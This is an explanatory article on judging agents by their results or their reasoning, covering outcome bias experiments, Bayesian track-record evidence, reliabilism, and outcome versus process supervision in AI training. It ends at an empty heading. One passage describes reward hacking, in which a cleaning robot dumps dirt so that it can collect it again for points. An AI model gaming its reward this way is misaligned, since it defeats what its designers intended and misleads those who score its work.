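# Judging an agent by its results or by its reasoning

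## What it means to judge by results or by reasoning

People can judge someone who makes a choice by the results of the choice, such as whether a patient recovered or an investment made money. They can also judge the person by the reasoning behind it, that is, what evidence the person gathered and how they interpreted it. People can judge companies and computer programs in the same two ways, and philosophers call anything that makes choices an agent.

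An outcome-based standard scores an agent only by the results of its choices, while a procedure-based standard scores it only by how it reached them. The two often agree, since careful reasoning tends to produce better results than careless reasoning. The disputes concern cases where they give different scores. These cases arise in ethics, the theory of knowledge, the theory of rational choice, and the engineering of artificial intelligence (AI), where developers have to decide what to reward a system for.

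### One bet, four cases

Suppose a bettor can stake $100 at even odds on an event with a 60% chance of happening. Winning brings a profit of $100 and losing costs $100. The expected result is the average over what could happen, weighted by probability:

0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = +$20

The bettor reviews the evidence, estimates a 60% chance of winning, places a bet with a stake they can afford, and loses. The realised result, meaning what actually happened, is −$100. A rival who has seen the same evidence ignores it and bets the other way on a hunch. The rival's bet has an expected result of −$20, but it wins.

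| | Wins $100 | Loses $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence and backs the event (expected +$20) | Good reasoning, good result: 60% of the time | Good reasoning, bad result: 40% of the time |
| Ignores the evidence and bets against the event (expected −$20) | Bad reasoning, good result: 40% of the time | Bad reasoning, bad result: 60% of the time |

Someone who judges by realised results sorts these cases by column, while someone who judges by reasoning sorts them by row. The cells where they disagree are not rare, since the hunch beats the evidence on two in five bets of this kind.

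Arguments about results and reasoning tend to conflate three contrasts. One is between realised and expected results. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. They consider his decision to cross rational, partly because engineers could not build a rational agent if rationality meant doing whatever turns out best, unless the agent could foresee the future.

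Judging one act also differs from judging a method, which is the general way an agent forms beliefs or chooses acts across many cases. An observer who cares only about realised results can still side with the losing bettor by considering many such bets instead of one. Over 100 independent bets like it, the average profit is $2,000 and the chance of losing money overall is under 2%.

Moral philosophers have long studied this contrast because consequentialists, who hold that right and wrong depend on consequences, need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most consequentialists judge whether an act is right by its consequences but don't recommend that people calculate those consequences before acting. Similarly, an investment is judged by its total return, but an ordinary investor may do best to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Rule consequentialists go further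 and judge an act by what would happen if people accepted a rule allowing it. For example, killing one healthy patient for organs that would save five others might have the best results as a single act, but a general rule permitting it would lead doctors to make bad guesses and keep frightened patients away from hospitals.

Judging in hindsight is easy to confuse with judging by realised results, but a judge can use hindsight before there is any result. Suppose the bet is on a horse to win a race, and after betting closes the stable admits that the horse is lame, so its chance is really 20%. The race hasn't been run yet, but the expected result has already fallen from +$20 to −$60. A judge who uses the new figure is judging by expected results, but in hindsight. The alternative is to judge by what the agent knew, though ignorance doesn't always excuse an agent. A pedestrian who steps into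 a busy road without looking has no evidence of a truck, but Russell and Norvig still count the step as irrational, because crossing without looking is too risky and the pedestrian could have looked first.

### Whose probabilities?

Judging an agent by its expected results falls between the outcome-based standard and the reasoning-based one, because an expectation depends on probabilities that somebody has to supply. Simon (2000), in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, complained that economists who brought probability into their theory of choice avoided saying where the decision maker's probabilities came from.

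The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a set of cases to show that our judgment of an act can depend on which probabilities we use. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he did not notice the rot. Carol notices it and serves the hamburger anyway, hoping for the best. Don, their son, feeds rotten meat to his little sister without knowing enough about food to see the danger. Everyone who eats the meat gets sick. Only Carol's act looks bad if we use the probabilities each agent actually assigned. Bob's also looks bad if we use the probabilities he would have reached had he paid attention. Don's looks bad only if we use the probabilities of somebody better informed than Don could be.

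The more closely the probabilities follow the agent's own evidence, the more judging expected results means judging how well the agent read that evidence. The two are never quite the same, though. Someone who backs the 60% event because the horse has a lucky name makes a choice with an expected value of +$20 on the evidence, but does so without any real reasoning.

### Outcome bias

Decision analysts regard the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary, but other people find it harder to keep in mind. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which people evaluated decisions after learning how they turned out. If a patient dies, an observer may reasonably suspect that the surgeon knew of some danger and ignored it. To rule out this kind of inference, Baron and Hershey gave their subjects all the relevant information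 the decision maker had, including probabilities, so the outcome gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success. Each student saw both endings, some way apart, and gave both the same rating in nearly half the pairs, so the design probably reduced the effect. Afterwards the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count.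 Seven said no, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

Another experiment used a choice about money instead of medicine, which gave subjects less reason to suspect hidden facts. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also thought better of a choice when the rejected option would have paid less.

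In the last experiment, partners who won had reasoned worse than partners who lost. Each subject's partner was a fellow student who chose which of two decks to draw from, and a red card won $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the mystery deck. The partner drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching after a red card was a mistake, because the draw was evidence that the mystery deck had a high proportion of red cards. Switching after a black card was sensible. Among subjects whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those whose partner lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

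The headline result came from only twenty students, a tiny sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and registered their main predictions in advance. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. That difference is 1.10 times the typical spread of the ratings, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. When the patient made the decision himself, the figure was 0.77. The study tested only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

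Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the outcome should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people chose the two lowest options. They still rated the decision higher after a success, so "bias" describes them well, as it does the seven students of 1988. The majority seem to have applied a standard they endorse, though they gave their opinion after rating the decision and may have been defending what they had just done. Calling the majority biased assumes that the procedure-based standard is the right one for the question, which a rating experiment cannot establish.

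### Simon's two kinds of rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". Economists meant substantive rationality, which describes behaviour that suits given goals within the limits the situation imposes. For example, fixed nutritional needs and fixed prices determine the cheapest adequate diet, whatever the eater's psychology. Psychologists meant procedural rationality, which describes behaviour that is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

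Simon's interest in procedure was practical. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. He needs a way to find a good route with a manageable amount of work, and telling him to take the shortest one doesn't give him that. Chess experts have the same problem. In the studies Simon drew on, they seldom considered as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stopped searching when a move looked good enough.

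Deliberation can also do worse than a simple rule. When psychologists asked people to predict the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's, nearly everyone looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time. Guessing this way is correct about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while guessing X every time is correct 70% of the time.

Simon's two kinds of rationality do not exactly match the two standards defined above. A substantively rational choice can still fail, since a favourable bet suits the bettor's goal even when it loses. Simon also judged procedures by their results, comparing how good a solution they find with how much computing effort they use. Anyone who calls a procedure good has to explain why, and the obvious first answer is that it usually works. Much of the disagreement among philosophers of knowledge is about whether there is any other answer.

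### What the judgement is for

Part of the disagreement over whether to judge an agent by its results or its reasoning goes away once the purpose of judging is clear. People use standards to praise and blame, to predict how an agent will do next time, and to train it, and there is no reason to expect one standard to be best for all three.

Blame tends to depend on what the agent could have known. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame. *Consequentialism* (2020) rejects that split, arguing that calling an act wrong already implies blame. If it did not, a person who unknowingly rescued the infant Hitler would have done wrong. Punishment seems to depend more directly on results. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that a bad accident raises blame mainly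 by making the person seem more negligent, whereas it raises punishment both in that way and directly. This may be reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey note, courts can rarely find out what a driver knew, and the severity of the harm is some clue to how negligent the driver was.

A judgment made only to predict future results doesn't have to be fair to the person being judged. A hospital choosing a surgeon wants future patients to live, and it can use the surgeon's record, the surgeon's reasoning or both. The outcome of a single decision adds almost nothing if the hospital already knows everything else about that decision, but a thousand outcomes may be the best evidence it will get if it can't see the surgeon's reasoning.

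Training differs from both because the judgement changes the agent. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* treats even moral judgement this way, arguing that people should judge acts by what the agent could reasonably have anticipated, because the aim is to improve future conduct rather than reward luck. Yet realised results can be a good basis for training even where they are a poor basis for blame. If bettors are paid for each win and charged for each loss over thousands of bets, backing the 60% event comes out ahead because the unlucky losses average out.

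Averaging over many results does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning robot that earns points for collecting dirt, so it dumps the dirt on the floor and collects it again. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Results can also arrive too late to be used for training. Ought, a research organisation that favours training AI systems on process, gives the example of forecasts several decades ahead. It also points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had no record of similar telescopes to rely on.

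### Some terms from machine learning

Engineers make present-day AI systems by training them. A language model is a program that produces text using adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers first set these numbers by having the program predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

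Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can grade this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, as well as the answer. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. Researchers who test models on mathematics often report final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning. A grader who reads the trace has more evidence than one who checks only the answer. But the model also generates the trace, and the grader cannot simply read the computation behind it from the model's internal values.

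## How much a success says about the method behind it

A hospital learns less about a surgeon's skill from a patient's survival when the patient would probably have survived under a bad surgeon too. If 99% of patients survive an operation whoever performs it, the hospital learns almost nothing about the surgeon from one more survivor.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Call a method sound if it reasons well enough to be right most of the time, and unsound otherwise. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. After a success:

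new odds that the method is sound = old odds × P(success | sound method) / P(success | unsound method)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the probability of success given a sound method. Statisticians call the whole fraction a likelihood ratio. Its size depends mostly on the bottom, because the top is close to its maximum of 1 for any decent method, while the bottom can be arbitrarily small.

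### The guess rate

Suppose an observer gives a method a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound method is right 95% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, an unsound method is right 50% of the time by guessing. A success is then 1.9 times as likely from a sound method as from an unsound one (0.95 / 0.5), so one success raises the chance that the method is sound from 50% to about 66%. If an unsound method would be right only once in a thousand tries, the ratio is 950, and one success raises the chance to 99.9%.

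Successes on independent questions multiply. Ten in a row on yes-or-no questions give a ratio of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of soundness, starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, g = 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% | 0.2% |
| One success, g = 0.001 | 950 | 99.9% | 49% |
| Ten successes, g = 0.5 | 613 | 99.8% | 38% |
| Nine successes and one failure, g = 0.5 | 32 | 97% | 3% |

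The last column is for an observer who thinks only one method in a thousand is sound. Ten straight successes should impress this observer too, but the method is still more likely than not to be a lucky guesser.

Winning a single bet at even odds is weaker evidence than any of these. The bettor who weighs the evidence wins 60% of the time and the one who follows a hunch wins 40%, so a win has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the chance that the bettor reasoned well was 50% before the bet, a win raises it to 60%.

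### Predicting 99 coin tosses

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from a fact its author already knew. Maher (1988) argued in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* that it normally does, and compared two cases. In one, a subject watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In the other, a subject writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match the list. The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to certainty in the second.

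The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Anyone can read back 99 known results, so sound and unsound methods succeed equally often and the ratio is 1. But a guesser has only about 1 chance in 6 × 10²⁹ of correctly predicting 99 coin tosses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Maher argues that we are far more likely to come across someone with a reliable method than a run of luck that long.

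We are probably even more likely to come across someone with a trick coin. A cheat would call the 99 tosses correctly just as surely as an honest forecaster with a reliable method, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, and no number of correct calls can distinguish them. Success only favours explanations that made it likely over explanations that didn't. To find out which of the remaining explanations is true, someone has to look at how the subject called the tosses.

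Maher also gives the real case of the chemist Dmitri Mendeleyev, who in 1871 arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight, noticed gaps in the pattern, and described three undiscovered elements in detail. Other chemists were sceptical of this kind of pattern-hunting. Once chemists had found two of the three elements, the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal without waiting for the third. Two more elements added very little data to the original 62, so Maher thinks people were persuaded by the evidence that Mendeleyev's method worked.

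Maher's proof assumes that the observer starts out unsure whether the method is reliable, since a success can't change a mind that is already certain. It also assumes that the mere fact that somebody made a prediction, or was shown the data first, is not a clue in itself. Maher imagines an experimenter who already knows all 100 results and asks for predictions only when the last toss was tails. A subject who predicts heads on the last toss will then be wrong, however many earlier calls were right.

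The order of events may matter less than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version by the philosopher Marc Lange in which the 99 coin tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who saw the tosses and the person who predicted them now deserve about equal trust on the 100th, because everyone can see the pattern. A track record is most useful when the observer can't see a good reason for the prediction.

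The other reply comes from Deborah Mayo, who says that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A teacher who adds up a class's exam scores and announces the average bases the claim entirely on known data. The claim's fit with the data is still excellent evidence for it, because a wrong average would not have fitted. Reading back coin tosses is worthless as evidence of foresight because people with no foresight can do it too, not because the results were already known.

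### Picking out the winners

Suppose 1,024 forecasters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each one. Each forecaster has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. A journalist who later looks for the best record will probably find a perfect one, even though all the forecasters were guessing.

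Suppose a reader hears only that someone at a firm of 1,024 forecasters correctly called ten events in a row, and wonders whether the firm has one sound forecaster or none. At least one such streak would occur 63% of the time with none and 85% of the time with one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.35, compared with 613 for the same record from a forecaster named in advance. A reader who began with a 50% belief that the firm has one sound forecaster would raise it to 57%.

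Choosing a winner afterwards doesn't always spoil the evidence, though. If half of the 1,024 forecasters used a sound method and the other half guessed, about 307 of the sound forecasters would get all ten questions right, compared with an average of 0.5 among the guessers. A winner picked from that group would almost certainly have used a sound method. Picking a winner is a problem when sound methods are rare, or when nobody knows how rare they are. *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes 2022) cites Magnus and Callender for a version of this problem in science, where we don't know how often proposed theories are true.

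A single researcher can create the same problem by testing many ideas and reporting the ones that worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to check, some would probably have turned up by chance.

Real questions are also rarely independent, and the figure of 613 is only valid if they are. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the presidential election in November 2024. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on all of them, so ten such successes may be little better evidence of a good method than one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that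 when researchers compare many AI forecasters, the top one is likely to be overrated for this reason. It is unclear whether current systems gamble like this, but people do. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said afterwards that they had tried to maximise their chance of winning, rather than their chance of getting each answer right.

If a lottery is the only way to get rich, every rich person bought a ticket, even though a ticket loses money on average. Testing forecasters over several separate periods helps distinguish a good method from a lucky gamble, because a gambler is unlikely to come out on top every time.

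### The right choice for the wrong reasons

The guess rate matters when AI developers train language models to compare answers. Such a model reads a question and two replies, writes a critique, and picks one reply as better. Developers can then use its picks as a reward for training other models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make the right pick with a bad critique, and compared this with how often they solve math problems correctly with bad reasoning.

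The mathematics task used a standard set of 500 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution and judged both the answer and the reasoning. The other task used pairs of replies that people had already compared, giving their reasons in writing. A model's pick counted as correct if it matched the human choice, and its critique counted as sound if it was similar enough to the human critique, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

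Mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics for every model, but common in the comparison task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a much smaller model trained specifically to compare answers. In one example, a model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the right one for its better structure and called both factually correct, but the human reviewer had rejected the other because of its historical errors.

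Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of possible answers. A faulty derivation can end in almost any number, so it seldom ends in the right one. With only two replies to choose from, a worthless critique still leads to the right pick about half the time. In the worked example above, one success at g = 0.5 left a 66% chance that the method was sound, and the shares of correct picks that came with sound critiques were 74%, 66% and 56%. These figures are close partly by luck, since these models may not have started at 50% and their bad critiques may have done better than chance. Still, the example gives a fair idea of how little one correct pick shows about the critique behind it.

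Developers who train models on mathematics often lower g by throwing out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to fill in the answer. They can't do this when the task is to choose between two replies. g can also be high when a question has many possible answers, because a shortcut can lead an unsound method to the right one, as happens on some hard science problems.

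These percentages are only as reliable as the judge, a language model that was also one of the models under test. When the researchers checked it against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, its verdicts matched their labels on 39 to 46, depending on how they scored similarity. That is too few errors to account for all of a 44% mismatch, but the sample was small and included none of the mathematics problems. A reasonable critique can also differ from what one human reviewer wrote.

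*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between two OpenAI models. o3 and o3-mini picked the better reply about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched human reasons almost 50% less. In one case, the user had asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and both models chose the same reply. Human experts had given four reasons for their judgement of the two replies. o3 found three of them, including that the rejected advertisements were too long. o3-mini found none, and favoured the chosen reply for its label "Under 100 Characters" and its emoji. Here too, a language model compared the reasons with the human ones, although a second language model gave nearly identical scores. Even the best of the 19 models in the study recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, so a low score is more useful for comparing models than for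 deciding that any one of them reasons badly.

### What a failure shows

The same formula applies to failures. On a yes-or-no question, the sound method fails 5% of the time and the guesser 50%, so one failure divides the odds that the method is sound by ten, lowering a 50% chance to 9%. Because a sound method so rarely fails, a failure here is stronger evidence than a success, which less than doubles the odds.

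When even good methods often fail, a failure is much weaker evidence of bad reasoning. The careful bettor loses 40% of the time and the one with the hunch loses 60%, so if we start out 50% confident that a bettor reasoned well, a loss only lowers that to 40%. This is why it is unfair to fire an investor over one bad trade but reasonable to worry about a pharmacist who gets one prescription wrong.

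In the comparison task, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong picks almost always came with flawed critiques, so they gave a model no credit for its critique when its pick was wrong. But this finding is partly a result of how they measured flaws. A model that prefers the reply people rejected will usually give reasons that people didn't give, and the study counted such reasons as flawed.

A failure can also have nothing to do with the method. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. Two sets of results agreed with Einstein and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third, saying that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Mayo defends the decision, while the philosopher Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate grounds to think the third result might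 have been reliable. The result alone couldn't show whether the theory or the equipment had failed, so the astronomers had to examine how they had obtained it.

### When the result comes too late

A judge can't enter the success or failure of a forecast about 2056 into the formula until 2056. Checking ten 30-year forecasts made one after another would take 300 years. Ten made at once could all be checked after 30 years, but they would depend on many of the same events.

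To avoid waiting for results, researchers often test AI forecasters by asking them to predict events that have already happened. These tests tend to leak the answers. For example, a test in 2025 might reuse a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. A forecaster that knows the test date can therefore infer that the answer is no. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could score over 80% on one set of questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. Leaks like these raise g, so a good score is weaker evidence of a good method.

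When there is no result, a judge can still read the reasoning or check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. A forecaster that gives Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning an election and somebody else a 70% chance has made a mistake, whoever wins. If it bet at those prices, it would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Trump wins and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else does, so it would spend $1.20 to get back $1.

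*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether checks of this kind predict accuracy. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The most useful check was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Across the forecasters, the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The simplest check, whether the chances of an event and its opposite add to 1, did much worse, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a limited range of forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

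Passing the consistency checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks without knowing anything about the world. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate.

Newer work suggests that the reasoning behind a forecast contains information that the probabilities leave out. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and tried several ways of making related forecasts agree. Adjusting the numbers to obey the rules of probability improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them made the score 4% worse. The best method, training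 a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and then revise them, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the same method improved it by only 2.7%.

The evidence for both substitutes comes from questions that already have answers. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on questions published between May and July 2026, and they needed the answers to show that reading the reasoning had helped. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have also released 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028. Anyone can run these checks now, but nobody can confirm until 2028 that the forecasters who do best on them are the most accurate. A judge who uses either approach on a forecast for 2056 has to assume that the signs of a good forecast are the same over thirty years as over a few months.

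## Reliability, good reasons and circular track records

A belief can be justified without being true. If the police plant overwhelming evidence against an innocent defendant, a careful juror may justifiably believe that the defendant is guilty. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. According to one influential view, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the believer formed it by a method that usually leads to true beliefs.

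Alvin Goldman set out this view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), starting from examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while seeing, remembering and reasoning well produce justified beliefs that are mostly true. Beliefs are also better justified when they are formed in a more reliable way. A hiker who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it in the distance, and close looks are right more often. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still counts the view among the leading theories of justification, though one with well-known problems.

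### Scoring methods by their results

In Goldman's theory, a belief can be guaranteed to be true and still be unjustified. Goldman imagines a student called Humperdink, whose fraudulent logic teacher claims that any statement made of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement because of this bogus rule, without noticing that the seventh alternative is "I exist". Nobody could believe this statement and be wrong, because a believer has to exist. But Humperdink's belief is unjustified, because he formed it by a bad method.

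Reliabilists judge a method by its results, meaning the share of true beliefs it produces, and then judge each belief by the method that produced it. Rule consequentialists treat acts in much the same way.

Reasoning needs a slightly different measure of reliability, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a reasoning process conditionally reliable if its conclusions are usually true when its premises are true. On his theory, a conclusion is justified if the premises were justified and the process was conditionally reliable. If an argument has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the result, the argument works only 36% of the time. Oddly, its conclusion still counts as justified on this theory. Goldman accepts this in a note, saying he was describing the ordinary idea of justification,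 which people formed without thinking about such cases.

The main rivals of reliabilism are internalist theories. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes Laurence BonJour's definition, on which a theory is internalist if everything needed to justify a belief has to be "cognitively accessible" to the believer. On this kind of view, the believer needs good reasons that they could find by reflecting, even if their method is reliable.

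Goldman thinks this requirement is too strict. Animals and young children seem to have justified beliefs, although they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from. An adult may remember that Lincoln was born in 1809 but not how they learned it, and Goldman would count the belief as justified if the original evidence was good.

### The clairvoyant and the demon's victim

BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism is the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance alone leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Norman's method is reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to call the belief justified. The belief looks irrational to BonJour, because as far as Norman can tell, it came out of nowhere. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist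 Theory of Justified Belief*, takes the case to indicate that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

Goldman's 1979 paper already contained a possible reply, devised for a different case. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They are lying and the memories are genuine, but Jones has no good reason to ignore his parents. Goldman therefore added the condition that a belief is unjustified if the believer could have used another reliable process, such as weighing evidence they already had, that would have made them give it up. A reliabilist could say that Norman, too, should have asked himself how he could know where the President was.

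This works less well for Norman than for Jones, because Jones has evidence against his memories, while BonJour gave Norman no evidence either way. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several reliabilist replies to the case fail. It proposes that Norman has a "higher-order" reason for doubt, meaning a reason to distrust the source of his belief rather than to think the President is elsewhere. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, rejects the objection itself, arguing that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what makes a thinker rational and responsible.

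BonJour's demand for reasons could also lead to an endless regress. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers the proposal that an experience can justify a belief only if the believer also has a justified belief that such experiences are a reliable guide. By the same argument, the experience and this second belief together are not enough unless the believer has a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. Alston concludes that at some point it must be enough that a condition holds, whether or not the believer can show that it does. He sees no reason not to stop at the first step, before requiring any belief about reliability.

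Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer attacked reliabilism from the opposite side in 1983. They described a victim whom a demon gives exactly the same experiences and apparent memories as you. The victim reasons just as carefully as you do, but nearly everything they believe about their surroundings is false. They seem to be as justified as you are, even though their methods are unreliable. If the victim is justified, reliability is not necessary for justification either.

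A careful bettor who loses one good bet can still expect to profit over a hundred such bets, but the demon's victim can't expect to do better over time, because the demon makes careful reasoning fail every time. Judging the victim's method instead of a single belief therefore doesn't help the victim, unless the judge measures the method's success outside the demon's world.

Several reliabilists judge a method by its success somewhere other than the believer's own surroundings. Goldman considered this for the case of a kind demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes a reliable method. One option is to measure a method's success only where nobody is rigging the results. Another is to measure it in our world, where careful observation works and wishful thinking doesn't. A careful observer deceived by a demon would then be justified, while a wishful thinker helped by one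 would not. But Goldman saw that a demon who has so far done nothing might be about to start granting wishes in our world too, which would make wishful thinking reliable here in the long run. He replied that people call beliefs justified when they come from methods that people believe to be reliable. This explains why we would still disapprove of wishful thinking, but it judges methods by our beliefs about their results instead of by the results themselves.

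*The New Evil Demon Problem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the reply that the victim's beliefs are unjustified. Baysan argues that reliabilists can keep their theory and still count those beliefs as justified, because reliability is a disposition, like fragility. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even if it never breaks, and perhaps the victim's eyesight is still reliable even though the demon keeps it from working. *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* (2021) disputes this.

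Both cases rely on how reasonable Norman and the victim seem to us, which may depend on why we are judging them. A newspaper editor who knew all the facts would want Norman as a source and would ignore the victim. Someone deciding which of them had been careless would blame Norman, if anyone.

### Which method gets the credit?

To score a method by its results, a judge first has to decide what the method was. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and forms the clearly justified belief that there is a maple near the house. Smith's method can be described as using eyesight, as recognising the shape of a leaf, or as naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. People who try to name trees behind solid obstructions are usually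 wrong, but Smith is right because glass is transparent.

Goldman had noticed that if a method is described so narrowly that somebody uses it only once, it is right either 100% of the time or never. He suggested counting only methods that apply to beliefs on any subject, which would exclude "believe whatever the Pope asserts", but admitted he had no exact rule.

Conee and Feldman look for a rule in common sense, in science and in the context of the conversation. Common-sense descriptions are too broad, because beliefs from the same method can differ greatly in how justified they are. A quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Science offers too many descriptions, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. Context doesn't supply a rule either, because a speaker can be wrong about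 the method. Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when Smith in fact recognised its song.

Reliabilists can easily get sensible verdicts by recognising only two methods, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence. Conee and Feldman point out that this is reliabilism in name only, because the quality of the believer's evidence determines the verdicts. They conclude that process reliabilism looks "hopeless" without a new idea.

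Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification has some version of the generality problem, but *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) denies this. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) treats part of the dispute as an empirical question about how often people agree when they judge reliability. If they mostly agree, they may be sorting methods in a shared way, even though nobody has managed to write down the rule.

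The same problem comes up whenever we judge someone by a track record. A hospital could judge a surgeon by all of the surgeon's operations, only the bypasses, or only the bypasses on diabetic patients over 80. The success rates may differ widely, and the last group may contain a single patient. A broad group includes many operations unlike the next one the surgeon will perform, while a narrow group has too few to show much.

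### The gauge that checks itself

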